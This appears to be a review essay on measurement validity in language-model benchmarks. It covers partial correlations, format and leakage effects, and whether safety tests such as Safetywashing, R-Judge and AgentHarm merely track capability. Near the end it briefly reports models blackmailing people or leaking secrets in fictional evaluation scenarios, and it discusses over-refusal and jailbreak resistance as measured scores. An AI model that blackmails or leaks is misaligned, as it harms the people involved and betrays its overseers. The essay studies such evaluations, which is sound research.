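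The differences between pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond kept a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval kept 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond fell to −0.80. Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution". The same two pairs also have the highest correlations when Krakauer removes only the trend in release dates, which doesn't have this arithmetic problem. Difficulty could also explain the grouping, since MATH and GPQA Diamond are the harder tests.

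The remedy is to build the index from other benchmarks, such as an average of coding, science and language tests in the invented example. The index should exclude all mathematics tests, not just AIME, because they would measure some of the mathematical skill that the partial correlation is supposed to detect.

An index also needs to be reliable, or it will remove too little of the effect of general strength. Suppose the two tests' true correlations with general strength are 0.90 and 0.85, but the index has a reliability of only 0.80. By Spearman's attenuation formula, the observed correlations with the index fall to 0.80 and 0.76. The partial correlation between the tests then rises from −0.07 to 0.36, and a researcher might mistake leftover general strength for a shared mathematical skill.

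Correcting for the noise is possible but risky. If 0.90 and 0.85 were instead the observed correlations, and the index had a reliability of 0.90, the correction would change the partial correlation from −0.07 to −0.71. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which deals with noisy measurements from trained models, recommends that before correcting any correlation, researchers check that both reliabilities are clearly above zero. They should then use the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small. If the data can't support a correction, they should say so. Averaging over more benchmarks is a safer way to get a reliable index.

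### Release date and size as substitutes

Some researchers measure a model's overall strength by its release date, its parameter count or the computing power used to train it. None of these is a test score, so they avoid the problem of an index that contains the tests being compared. But they are weak measures of strength. A small, cheap model and a flagship model can have the same release date, and developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts and training compute secret. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where sizes are public, Hardy and colleagues linked only about 40% of the variance in scores to size.

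In Krakauer's data, a linear trend in release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive. In the invented example, suppose release date correlates at 0.70 with both AIME and the geometry test. Controlling for date would leave a partial correlation of 0.51 between the two tests, while controlling for the better measure of strength leaves −0.07. The 0.51 would look like good evidence of a shared mathematical skill, though general strength could account for all of it.

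### Removing part of the skill itself

Controlling for strength can also remove too much. Mathematical skill is probably part of general strength, since reasoning that a model learns from mathematics may help with science and coding. Many indices also include mathematics tests, and an AIME-style contest has the third-largest weight in Epoch AI's first component. Removing such a component from scores on the geometry test and AIME would remove some of the mathematical skill they measure. Controlling for release date has the same problem. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of twelve benchmarks, date accounts for half the variance in the main factor (R² = 0.505), but Zhu points out that this half includes real progress.

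The fall to 0.021 in *SkillEval* may come from controlling for too much. Its 38 subtasks overlap heavily with the skills it tries to estimate, so a model's accuracy on the subtasks already contains most of the information that its skill profile could add.

A partial correlation near zero therefore means that models unusually good at AIME for their overall strength don't tend to be unusually good at geometry too. That is relevant to a claim about a shared mathematical skill beyond general strength, but it doesn't show that the geometry test fails to measure mathematics. Someone who only wants a model that solves geometry problems can use the unadjusted scores, because it doesn't matter to them whether the model is good at geometry in particular or at everything.

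Authors who adjust for overall model strength should report the ordinary correlation alongside partial correlations from more than one control. For the invented test, they could report r = 0.75, a partial correlation of −0.07 when controlling for an index of non-mathematical benchmarks, and one of 0.51 when controlling for release date. Readers could then see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of control.

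## Answer format, prompting and other causes of disagreement between tests

General strength and random error leave 22% of the variance in the invented geometry scores unexplained. That 22% may come from a skill in geometry, but it could also come from a method effect (a difference in how the two tests ask for answers and mark them) or from leaked AIME questions.

These causes lower a correlation only if they affect some models more than others. An error in the answer key that lowers every model's score by five points leaves r unchanged. But the correct answers on the geometry test might be exact values such as 5√3, while models C, E, G, I and K usually give decimals. If the scoring program rejects decimals and each of the five loses 15 points, fixing the program would raise r with AIME from 0.75 to 0.92, and R² from 0.56 to 0.84. Given the KR-20 reliabilities, two tests of the same skill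 should reach only about 0.82. The fault would not be visible in the scatter plot, because the five models would just look weak at geometry.

These five models are the furthest below the regression line, so the example is close to a worst case. Even so, a 15-point loss for five randomly chosen models would account for about 24% of the variance in the geometry scores, enough to cover the unexplained 22%.

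### Formats, prompts and scoring rules

Benchmarks have no standard format, so a new test often differs from the older one in format as well as subject. Bean and colleagues found that 46.4% of the articles they reviewed used free responses for at least some questions, and 40.0% used multiple choice. Most (81.3%) scored at least some answers by exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a reference, and 17.1% had another language model judge some answers.

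Changing the format can reorder models even when the topic stays the same. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of questions about Hinduism. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice set ranked almost last on questions that asked them to complete a passage. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models with closed questions, rating scales and open questions, and changing the format often reversed their ranking. Neither result is strong evidence about mathematics, because the two sets on Hinduism probably differ in content as well as format, and small differences in scores can reorder three models.

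The prompt can also affect scores on mathematics tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran MATH-500 with and without a chat template, the fixed markers that show a chatbot where the user's question begins and ends. The template greatly lowered the scores of two Qwen base models, which had not been trained on it. If the geometry test shows its diagrams as images, a model can also lose points by misreading them, as happened with the image version of NeuroCognition's pattern puzzles.

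Refusals can distort a score even more. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on any test with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its low score is therefore poor evidence of how much the model knows.

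A geometry test would rarely provoke refusals, but a token limit could cut off a long solution before the answer. Balunovic and colleagues check for this by flagging suspiciously short outputs. They also flag cases where the right answer appears in a model's reasoning but the grading program fails to extract it. A second language model judges whether each final answer matches the correct one, and a person inspects every case where the judge and the program disagree. The geometry test's developers would have only 1,200 answers to check, 100 from each of twelve models.

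### Two runs of the same test

Two sets of results can correlate weakly even when they come from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with those published by HELM, a large public evaluation project. The two sets had 14 benchmarks and three models in common. HELM's prompts included worked examples to show models the expected form of an answer, while Desai and colleagues gave instructions but no examples. On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings of the models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.25.

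The models' outputs show that the tests' format rules caused some of the failures. On a test called Dyck, Llama-2-70B gave no answer that the program could score. Several of the four tests allowed only 25 tokens, which is enough for a model that has learned from examples to answer briefly, but not for one that starts with an explanation. On a test called bAbI, the prompt told models to answer with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not get these right, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

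The average of 0.25 is very rough, because with three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Desai and colleagues also chose these four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, and the other ten averaged 0.74. The two runs differed in more than prompting. HELM always took the model's most likely output, while Desai and colleagues sampled outputs at random, and HELM used the base versions of Llama 2 instead of the chat versions. On EntityMatching, one of the ten benchmarks they kept, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 17.6% in their run and 85.1% in HELM's. The comparison therefore can't show how often prompting alone lowers a correlation. It does show that an author who finds a correlation of 0.25 should read the outputs before proposing a new skill to explain it.

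### Leaked questions on the older test

A model that saw a test's questions in training may score higher than its skill warrants. Balunovic and colleagues measured this on AIME by comparing models' scores on the 2024 contest, whose questions were widely available online, with their scores on the 2025 contest. One year's contest may be harder than the other's, so they used the scores of human contestants at the same percentile in each year, who should be about equally skilled, to estimate which 2024 score matches each 2025 score. Many models scored 10–20% above that estimate on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% above it. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

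Unequal gains of this kind lower a correlation. In the invented example, model K scores 81% on AIME but 51% on geometry. If 20 of its AIME points came from remembered questions, its score without them would be 61%, and R² for the twelve models would be 0.64 instead of 0.56. A gain of 20 points for every model would have left R² unchanged, as long as no model reached the maximum score. This may be why AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 still correlate at 0.97 in the *SKYLENAGE Technical Report*, despite the leak.

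MATH-500 has leaked too. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word, and both answered 2% or fewer correctly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar contrast between MATH-500 and AIME 2025 for Qwen3 base models.

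A model can also complete a problem correctly because the ending is easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on 60 recent AIME problems. Given 60% of the text, no model reproduced the rest exactly, which supports the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". The test can also miss leaks. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but it may still benefit from what the original model had memorized. A low reproduction rate therefore doesn't prove that a score is free of leakage.

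An alternative is to change the numbers in the problems, as Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. They made five new versions of each of 115 MATH problems and tried to keep the difficulty the same. All 33 models scored lower on the new versions, but by different amounts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B both scored 87.8% on the originals, then 72.7% and 81.0% on the new versions. Leakage could explain the difference, but the smaller model may instead be less consistent when the numbers change.

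These unequal drops hardly affect the correlation across all 33 models, which is 0.99 on the published scores. Scores on the original problems range from 39% to 100%, and differences of a few points are small compared with that range. Among the 16 models that scored between 80% and 93%, the correlation is 0.82 (R² = 0.67). Some of the unexplained 33% of the variance is random error, since there were only 115 original problems, but none of it can come from a change of topic.

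### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Checking outputs and looking for leaks can rule out particular faults, but to measure how much the format itself contributes, researchers need to vary skill and format separately. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a design for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They regarded every test as a combination of a trait, which it should measure, and a method, which could be used equally well to measure something else, with both affecting the scores.

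In a 1937 study of drives in animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box. A researcher who had seen only the 0.87 might have concluded that hunger and thirst were nearly the same drive.

Suppose the developers of the invented geometry test write a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test for both geometry and algebra. The table gives invented correlations between these four tests, with reliabilities in parentheses.

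| | Geometry, multiple choice | Algebra, multiple choice | Geometry, written | Algebra, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, multiple choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.91) | | |
| Geometry, written | 0.70 | 0.60 | (0.94) | |
| Algebra, written | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 | (0.93) |

Campbell and Fiske would look for four things:

- Tests of the same skill in different formats should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.70 and 0.72, which is evidence of convergent validity.
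- Those values should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither skill nor format. They are, since the latter are 0.60 and 0.58.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different skills in the same format. They aren't, because those are 0.80 and 0.78.
- The skills should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the format. Checking this takes at least three skills, since two skills have only one correlation per format.

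Sharing a format raises the average correlation between two tests from 0.59 to 0.79, while sharing a skill raises it only to 0.71. Geometry and algebra are distinguishable in these data, but format affects the scores more. Someone with only the multiple-choice geometry test and the written algebra test would find a correlation of 0.58 and might attribute the low correlation entirely to the difference in subject. Rewriting the algebra test as multiple choice would raise the correlation to 0.80.

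Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests often failed the third comparison, and some failed even the second. A classic example is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognizing mental states, correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated with parts of an ordinary mental ability test at 0.29 to 0.48, so the results gave no evidence that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

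Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the matrix's original comparisons use observed correlations, which random error lowers, and include no significance tests. Their version corrects for error and formally tests each comparison. But they demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people, and a benchmark author with twelve models could not expect precise results from it.

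It can also be unclear whether following the answer format counts as part of the test method or part of the skill being measured. Format errors distort the scores if the aim is to measure only geometry, but following the format is part of the skill if software has to read the answers.

### Shared concept and shared format in real benchmarks

Existing benchmarks rarely come in matched sets like the four invented tests, so Desai and colleagues adapted the comparisons to the benchmarks available. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their developers wanted to measure. The capability groups were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The researchers excluded four saturated benchmarks and the four that disagreed with HELM, then calculated Spearman correlations between the remaining 48.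 They resampled whole model families to get confidence intervals.

On average, capability benchmarks correlated as strongly with tests of other concepts as with tests of the same concept, with a difference of 0.00 to two decimal places. This excludes summarization, which was an exception. If reasoning and knowledge are separate skills, two reasoning tests should agree better with each other than with a knowledge test. Since they didn't on average, knowing that two of these tests share a label doesn't help predict a model's rank on one from its rank on the other.

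The set-up may have contributed to this result. Desai and colleagues gave models at most five tokens to answer each multiple-choice question and told them to reply with only a letter. Many models therefore had to answer reasoning questions without writing out any steps, which may have made those questions more like tests of knowledge.

The average correlation between benchmarks for the same safety concept was 0.29 lower than between benchmarks for the same capability concept. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because a concept such as bias may cover several things that need not correlate.

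They then asked whether a shared scoring format predicts agreement better than a shared concept, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers scored by exact matching, and free answers scored by a language model. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into two, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

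This is weaker evidence for a format effect than it seems, because every benchmark in the comparison that used a language model as judge was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, used another format. The regression could therefore barely separate the effect of using a language model as judge from the effect of testing refusal. The SG-Bench result does suggest a format effect, since that test grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with other refusal benchmarks, but it is a single case. Desai and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the default judge with a different model, so one judge's quirks are unlikely to be responsible. Changing the judge doesn't remove the overlap between format and concept, however.

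Their comparison of bias benchmarks is more convincing because it is closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. Some of these benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If the scores reflected gender bias and racial bias, two tests of gender bias should agree better than the gender and race scores from one test. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different groups on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

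### Benchmarks that side with another concept

Desai and colleagues also tested whether some benchmarks fit a different concept better than the one they were labelled with. They took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of the other concept, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with tests of its own. A positive result means that the benchmark correlates more strongly with tests of the other concept.

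BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a reader could have mistaken better reasoning for less bias.

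Bias benchmarks correlate weakly with each other, so BBQ could correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks even if its correlation with reasoning isn't very high. BBQ and several of the reasoning benchmarks also use multiple choice, which may explain part of their correlation. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't measure bias alone, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning.

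Models score well on refusal benchmarks by declining harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average correlation between the two types was −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, agreed better with its own group than with any of the three capability groups tested, by 0.52 to 0.62.

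### One ability or two

Correlations between total scores can hide differences on individual questions. Desai and colleagues therefore tested whether one ability per model, or a separate ability for each of two benchmarks, better predicts which questions the model gets right. They could do this for 37 benchmarks whose answers are marked simply right or wrong. They used the same kind of S-shaped formula as Ho and colleagues but applied it to single questions, so a model's chance of a correct answer depends on its ability, θ, minus the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they held back 20% of the answers, fitted the formula once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark, and used both versions to predict the held-back answers.

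They measured success by AUC, the chance that a version gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the AUC improved with two abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
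| One reasoning and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, adding a second ability should help most for pairs with one test of each. It helped slightly more for pairs of reasoning tests, which agrees with the correlations.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret. Both versions give each question its own difficulty, which already predicts many of the answers, so a second ability can't add much even if it is real. The published intervals are narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for reasoning with knowledge), but they come from resampling questions, not models, so they don't show how the result would change with a different set of models.

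The formula also assumes that each benchmark depends on a single ability and that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that not all benchmarks will meet the first assumption. With one shared θ, a model that is better at one test must also be better at the other. If a single tendency to refuse helps on refusal tests and hurts on over-refusal tests, the formula can't represent it as one ability. Desai and colleagues reversed some scores to avoid this problem with privacy and unsafe behaviour, but apparently not with refusal. The gain of 0.062 therefore shows that one test can't replace the other, but the two could still measure opposite ends of one trait.

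In a few cases the two methods disagreed. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlated at 0.57 with EntityMatching, from the reasoning group, yet adding a second ability improved the AUC by 0.063. Similar rankings of models don't guarantee that one ability explains the individual answers.

### The general factor in these comparisons

Desai and colleagues caution that benchmark papers often define their concepts vaguely, so a low correlation within a group may reflect different definitions rather than faulty tests. They also note that their results describe one set of models, although eight of the nine main findings held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The ninth had the same direction in both halves but was less certain with fewer models.

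They also did not remove the general factor, which could hide a real skill. Suppose knowledge tests correlate with general strength at 0.95 and reasoning tests at 0.80, and a separate reasoning skill adds 0.10 to the correlation between any two reasoning tests. Two reasoning tests would then correlate at 0.80² + 0.10, or 0.74, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test would correlate at 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. The reasoning skill would not show up in these plain correlations. After controlling for general strength, however, the partial correlation would be 0.10/0.36, or 0.28, for the two reasoning tests and zero for the mixed pair.

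## Safety tests that turn out to track general ability

Test developers would welcome the hypothetical geometry test's correlation of 0.75 with AIME as evidence that it measures mathematics. The same correlation between a new honesty test and general ability would be a problem, because a higher honesty score might only mean that the model is stronger. Critics of safety benchmarks use such correlations as evidence against a test.

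### The capability score in *Safetywashing*

This use goes back to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which uses the word to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a truthfulness test.

To measure general capability, the researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance, gave each model a single capability score. They repeated this for 27 base models, which developers have not yet tuned to act as assistants, and the first component accounted for 78% of the variance.

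They then ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman correlations with the capability score. None of the main safety benchmarks was part of the capability score, which avoids the distortion caused by controlling for an index that contains the test. They also tried using training compute instead of the capability score for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate, and got mostly similar results.

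For comparison, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their 12 capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low, but did not derive that cutoff.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | ρ with capability, chat models | ρ with capability, base models |
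|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Helpful conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBQ, enough information given | Answering despite stereotypes | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| BBQ, too little information given | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 |
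| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around refusals | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated strongly with capability. QuALITY and GPQA (correlation 0.78) were standard tests in research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but both are ordinary question-answering exams.

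R² doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative, which matters here. WMDP has about the same R² with capability as QuALITY, but stronger models get lower safety scores on WMDP because it counts correct answers about weapons as unsafe. A developer can't raise that score just by training a stronger model, so WMDP isn't open to safetywashing.

Some correlations differ considerably between base and chat models, although Ren and colleagues write that the results don't change markedly for base models. Their statement is true of the strongly correlated tests, but for human-written jailbreaks, R² is 0.63 among base models and 0.10 among chat models. Stronger base models probably write more usable answers to harmful requests, while chat models have had safety training that differs between developers. The correlation therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the test's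 content.

The models also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. All of them date from 2024 or earlier.

Ren and colleagues recommend that designers report the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark and aim for a low one. They also want developers to claim a safety improvement only when it exceeds what general progress would explain.

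Later work supports the finding that scores on safety benchmarks don't all rise with ability. If they did, they should correlate with each other about as strongly as scores on capability tests do, but in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* the correlations were weaker. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), concludes that capability and safety have improved only partly together. Training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than we would expect from general progress alone.

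### The same answers under different scoring rules

A test's correlation with capability can change completely when only the scoring rule changes. One example in *Safetywashing* is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

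Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), and they differ only because the second model is more accurate. On MMLU, a safety score based on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while one based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

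In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and judges whether each is safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The correlations below are for 20 models.

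| R-Judge metric | What it measures | ρ with MMLU | ρ with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Share of safe records labelled safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Recall | Share of unsafe records labelled unsafe | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of specificity and recall | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 | Official score, which combines recall with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct | 0.76 | 0.62 |

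An author could use specificity to argue that R-Judge is nearly independent of general knowledge, or balanced accuracy to argue that it mostly tracks general knowledge. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, which balanced accuracy and F1 include. That can't be the whole explanation, since recall alone correlates with MMLU at only 0.40.

Models also differ in how readily they call a record unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B has a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which implies a recall of about 1.00, so it labels almost everything unsafe. GPT-4.1-nano has a specificity of 0.79 but a recall of only about 0.39. Despite the large gap in specificity, neither model is good at telling safe records from unsafe ones. A tendency to say "unsafe" raises recall and lowers specificity, so its effect largely cancels out in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two. Balanced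 accuracy therefore mostly measures skill at telling the records apart, and stronger models seem to have more of that skill.

The official F1 score has a different flaw. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

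### Correlations that changed as models were added

R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when they tested more. After the first nine, they could have concluded that the test mainly measured general knowledge. A confidence interval would not have been enough to prevent this mistake, because the usual one for nine models runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. Such an interval is reliable only if later models resemble the first nine, and the later ones apparently didn't.

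Something similar happened with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm safety correlated with R-Judge specificity at −0.64, which seemed to show that models that refuse harmful tasks also see danger in harmless records. Among 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

They drew random sets of seven from the 18 models to see how easily chance could produce such a pattern. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what two unrelated rankings would give. The correlation of 0.02 isn't stable either, since leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to 0.39.

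The correlation between general knowledge and safe behaviour also changed. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one knowledge score and compared it with how often models avoided blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. The knowledge score's correlation with jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change is statistically clear, and they treat the findings as exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results. These shifts are still a good reason not to quote one correlation as a permanent property of a safety test.

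### Why a strong correlation doesn't make the property unreal

TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability has several possible explanations. The test may measure general knowledge rather than truthfulness. Stronger models may repeat fewer myths because they know more, which would be a real improvement for users. Newer models also tend to be stronger and may have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if ability had no effect on truthfulness.

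Ren and colleagues accept that improvement on these tests may be real. They argue that if a test captures a safety property and correlates strongly with capability, the property will probably improve as models get stronger, so safety researchers should work on something else. This argument is about research priorities and holds even if the test is valid. The correlation also weakens a claim that a safety technique worked, unless the model scores higher than its capability predicts.

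A stronger model can score better on a real property, such as truthfulness, and still be more dangerous overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) points out that GPT-5 could be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it could help with weapon design, which GPT-2 could not do.

### Noise passes a low-correlation requirement

Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark", but in their methods section they treat it as a sign that a test measures something distinct from capability. A test that produced only noise would also tend to have a low correlation. If a benchmark gave 26 models random scores, its correlation with capability would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√25, or 0.2. It would fall below their cut-off of 0.40 about 98% of the time.

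Designers could also meet the requirement for a low correlation with capability by making a test less reliable. Suppose a 200-question safety test has a reliability of 0.90 and would correlate with capability at 0.80 if it had no random error. Spearman's attenuation formula gives an observed correlation of about 0.76. Cutting the test to seven questions would lower its reliability to about 0.24 and the observed correlation to about 0.39, which counts as low.

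Score ceilings can have the same effect. Most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, one of the ethics tests in *Safetywashing*, so its modest correlations (0.47 for chat models and 0.26 for base models) are hard to interpret.

Reports on a safety benchmark should give its reliability as well as its correlation with general capability. Wang and colleagues calculated reliability by splitting each test's questions into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. After they adjusted for the halves being shorter than the full test, R-Judge specificity had a reliability of 0.99 and AgentHarm 0.96, so the choice of questions can't explain specificity's weak correlation with MMLU. But a model could get a perfect specificity score without recognizing any danger, by calling every record safe.

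A correlation near zero can also come from two effects that cancel out. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI phone agents on 700 moments when the next tap could be harmful, such as when a payment page appears although the user only asked for a song. The study recorded whether each agent took the safe action, took the unsafe one or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest agent on ordinary phone tasks, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%.

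In the published scores, success on ordinary tasks has a correlation of −0.01 with avoiding the unsafe action. A standard that favors low correlation with general ability would therefore treat harmlessness as an almost ideal safety score, even though weak agents can be harmless because they can't operate the phone and strong ones because they stop and ask. Leaving out AutoGLM raises the correlation to 0.70.

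Tang and colleagues separate these cases by counting only moments when an agent took a relevant action. Ordinary ability correlates at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only at 0.24 with choosing the safe one. They conclude that ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. The three-way scoring is a clear improvement, but the 0.24 correlation also depends on AutoGLM, rising to 0.71 without it. Eight agents are too few to settle how ability and safe choices are related.

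AgentHarm has the same weakness, since a model that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails counts as safe. However, AgentHarm has better evidence in its favor than a low correlation with capability. After controlling for the knowledge score, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (19 models, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Noise would produce such agreement only by luck. They interpret the correlation as convergent evidence about compliance with harmful requests, not about safety in general. Both tests used OpenAI models as graders, which could inflate the correlation, but it was nearly as strong (0.67) when a Gemini model judged how often each model refused the AgentHarm tasks.

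### The defence of capability correlations

Defenders use the correlation as evidence without claiming that it settles whether a test is valid. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about *Safetywashing*, argues that researchers need some evidence about which safety problems will disappear as models grow. It argues that measured correlations are a better guide than verbal arguments, which had predicted those correlations badly. For example, robustness to deliberately misleading inputs sounds like one property, but tests of it correlated differently with capability: 0.46 to 0.82 for older tests, which alter or select difficult text, and −0.28 to −0.43 for jailbreak tests.

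A commenter, shash42, objected that such correlations reflect past AI development more than the benchmark itself. Authors could also deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with special safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the numbers depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but called them "a practical starting point" for finding the problems that will persist. adamk suggested comparing only models trained with similar methods, or even models from a single family.

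The later results from Wang and colleagues support the objection. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini have similar knowledge scores, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking almost every time (0.99), while DeepSeek-V3 rarely did (0.19). Differences in the developers' training probably explain much of that gap, though the knowledge score may also miss differences in ability. Comparisons among models from the same developer are not yet any clearer. The correlation between knowledge and the blackmail and leaking score ranges from −1.00 among four Mistral models to 0.71 among five Anthropic models, but samples that small can produce almost any value.

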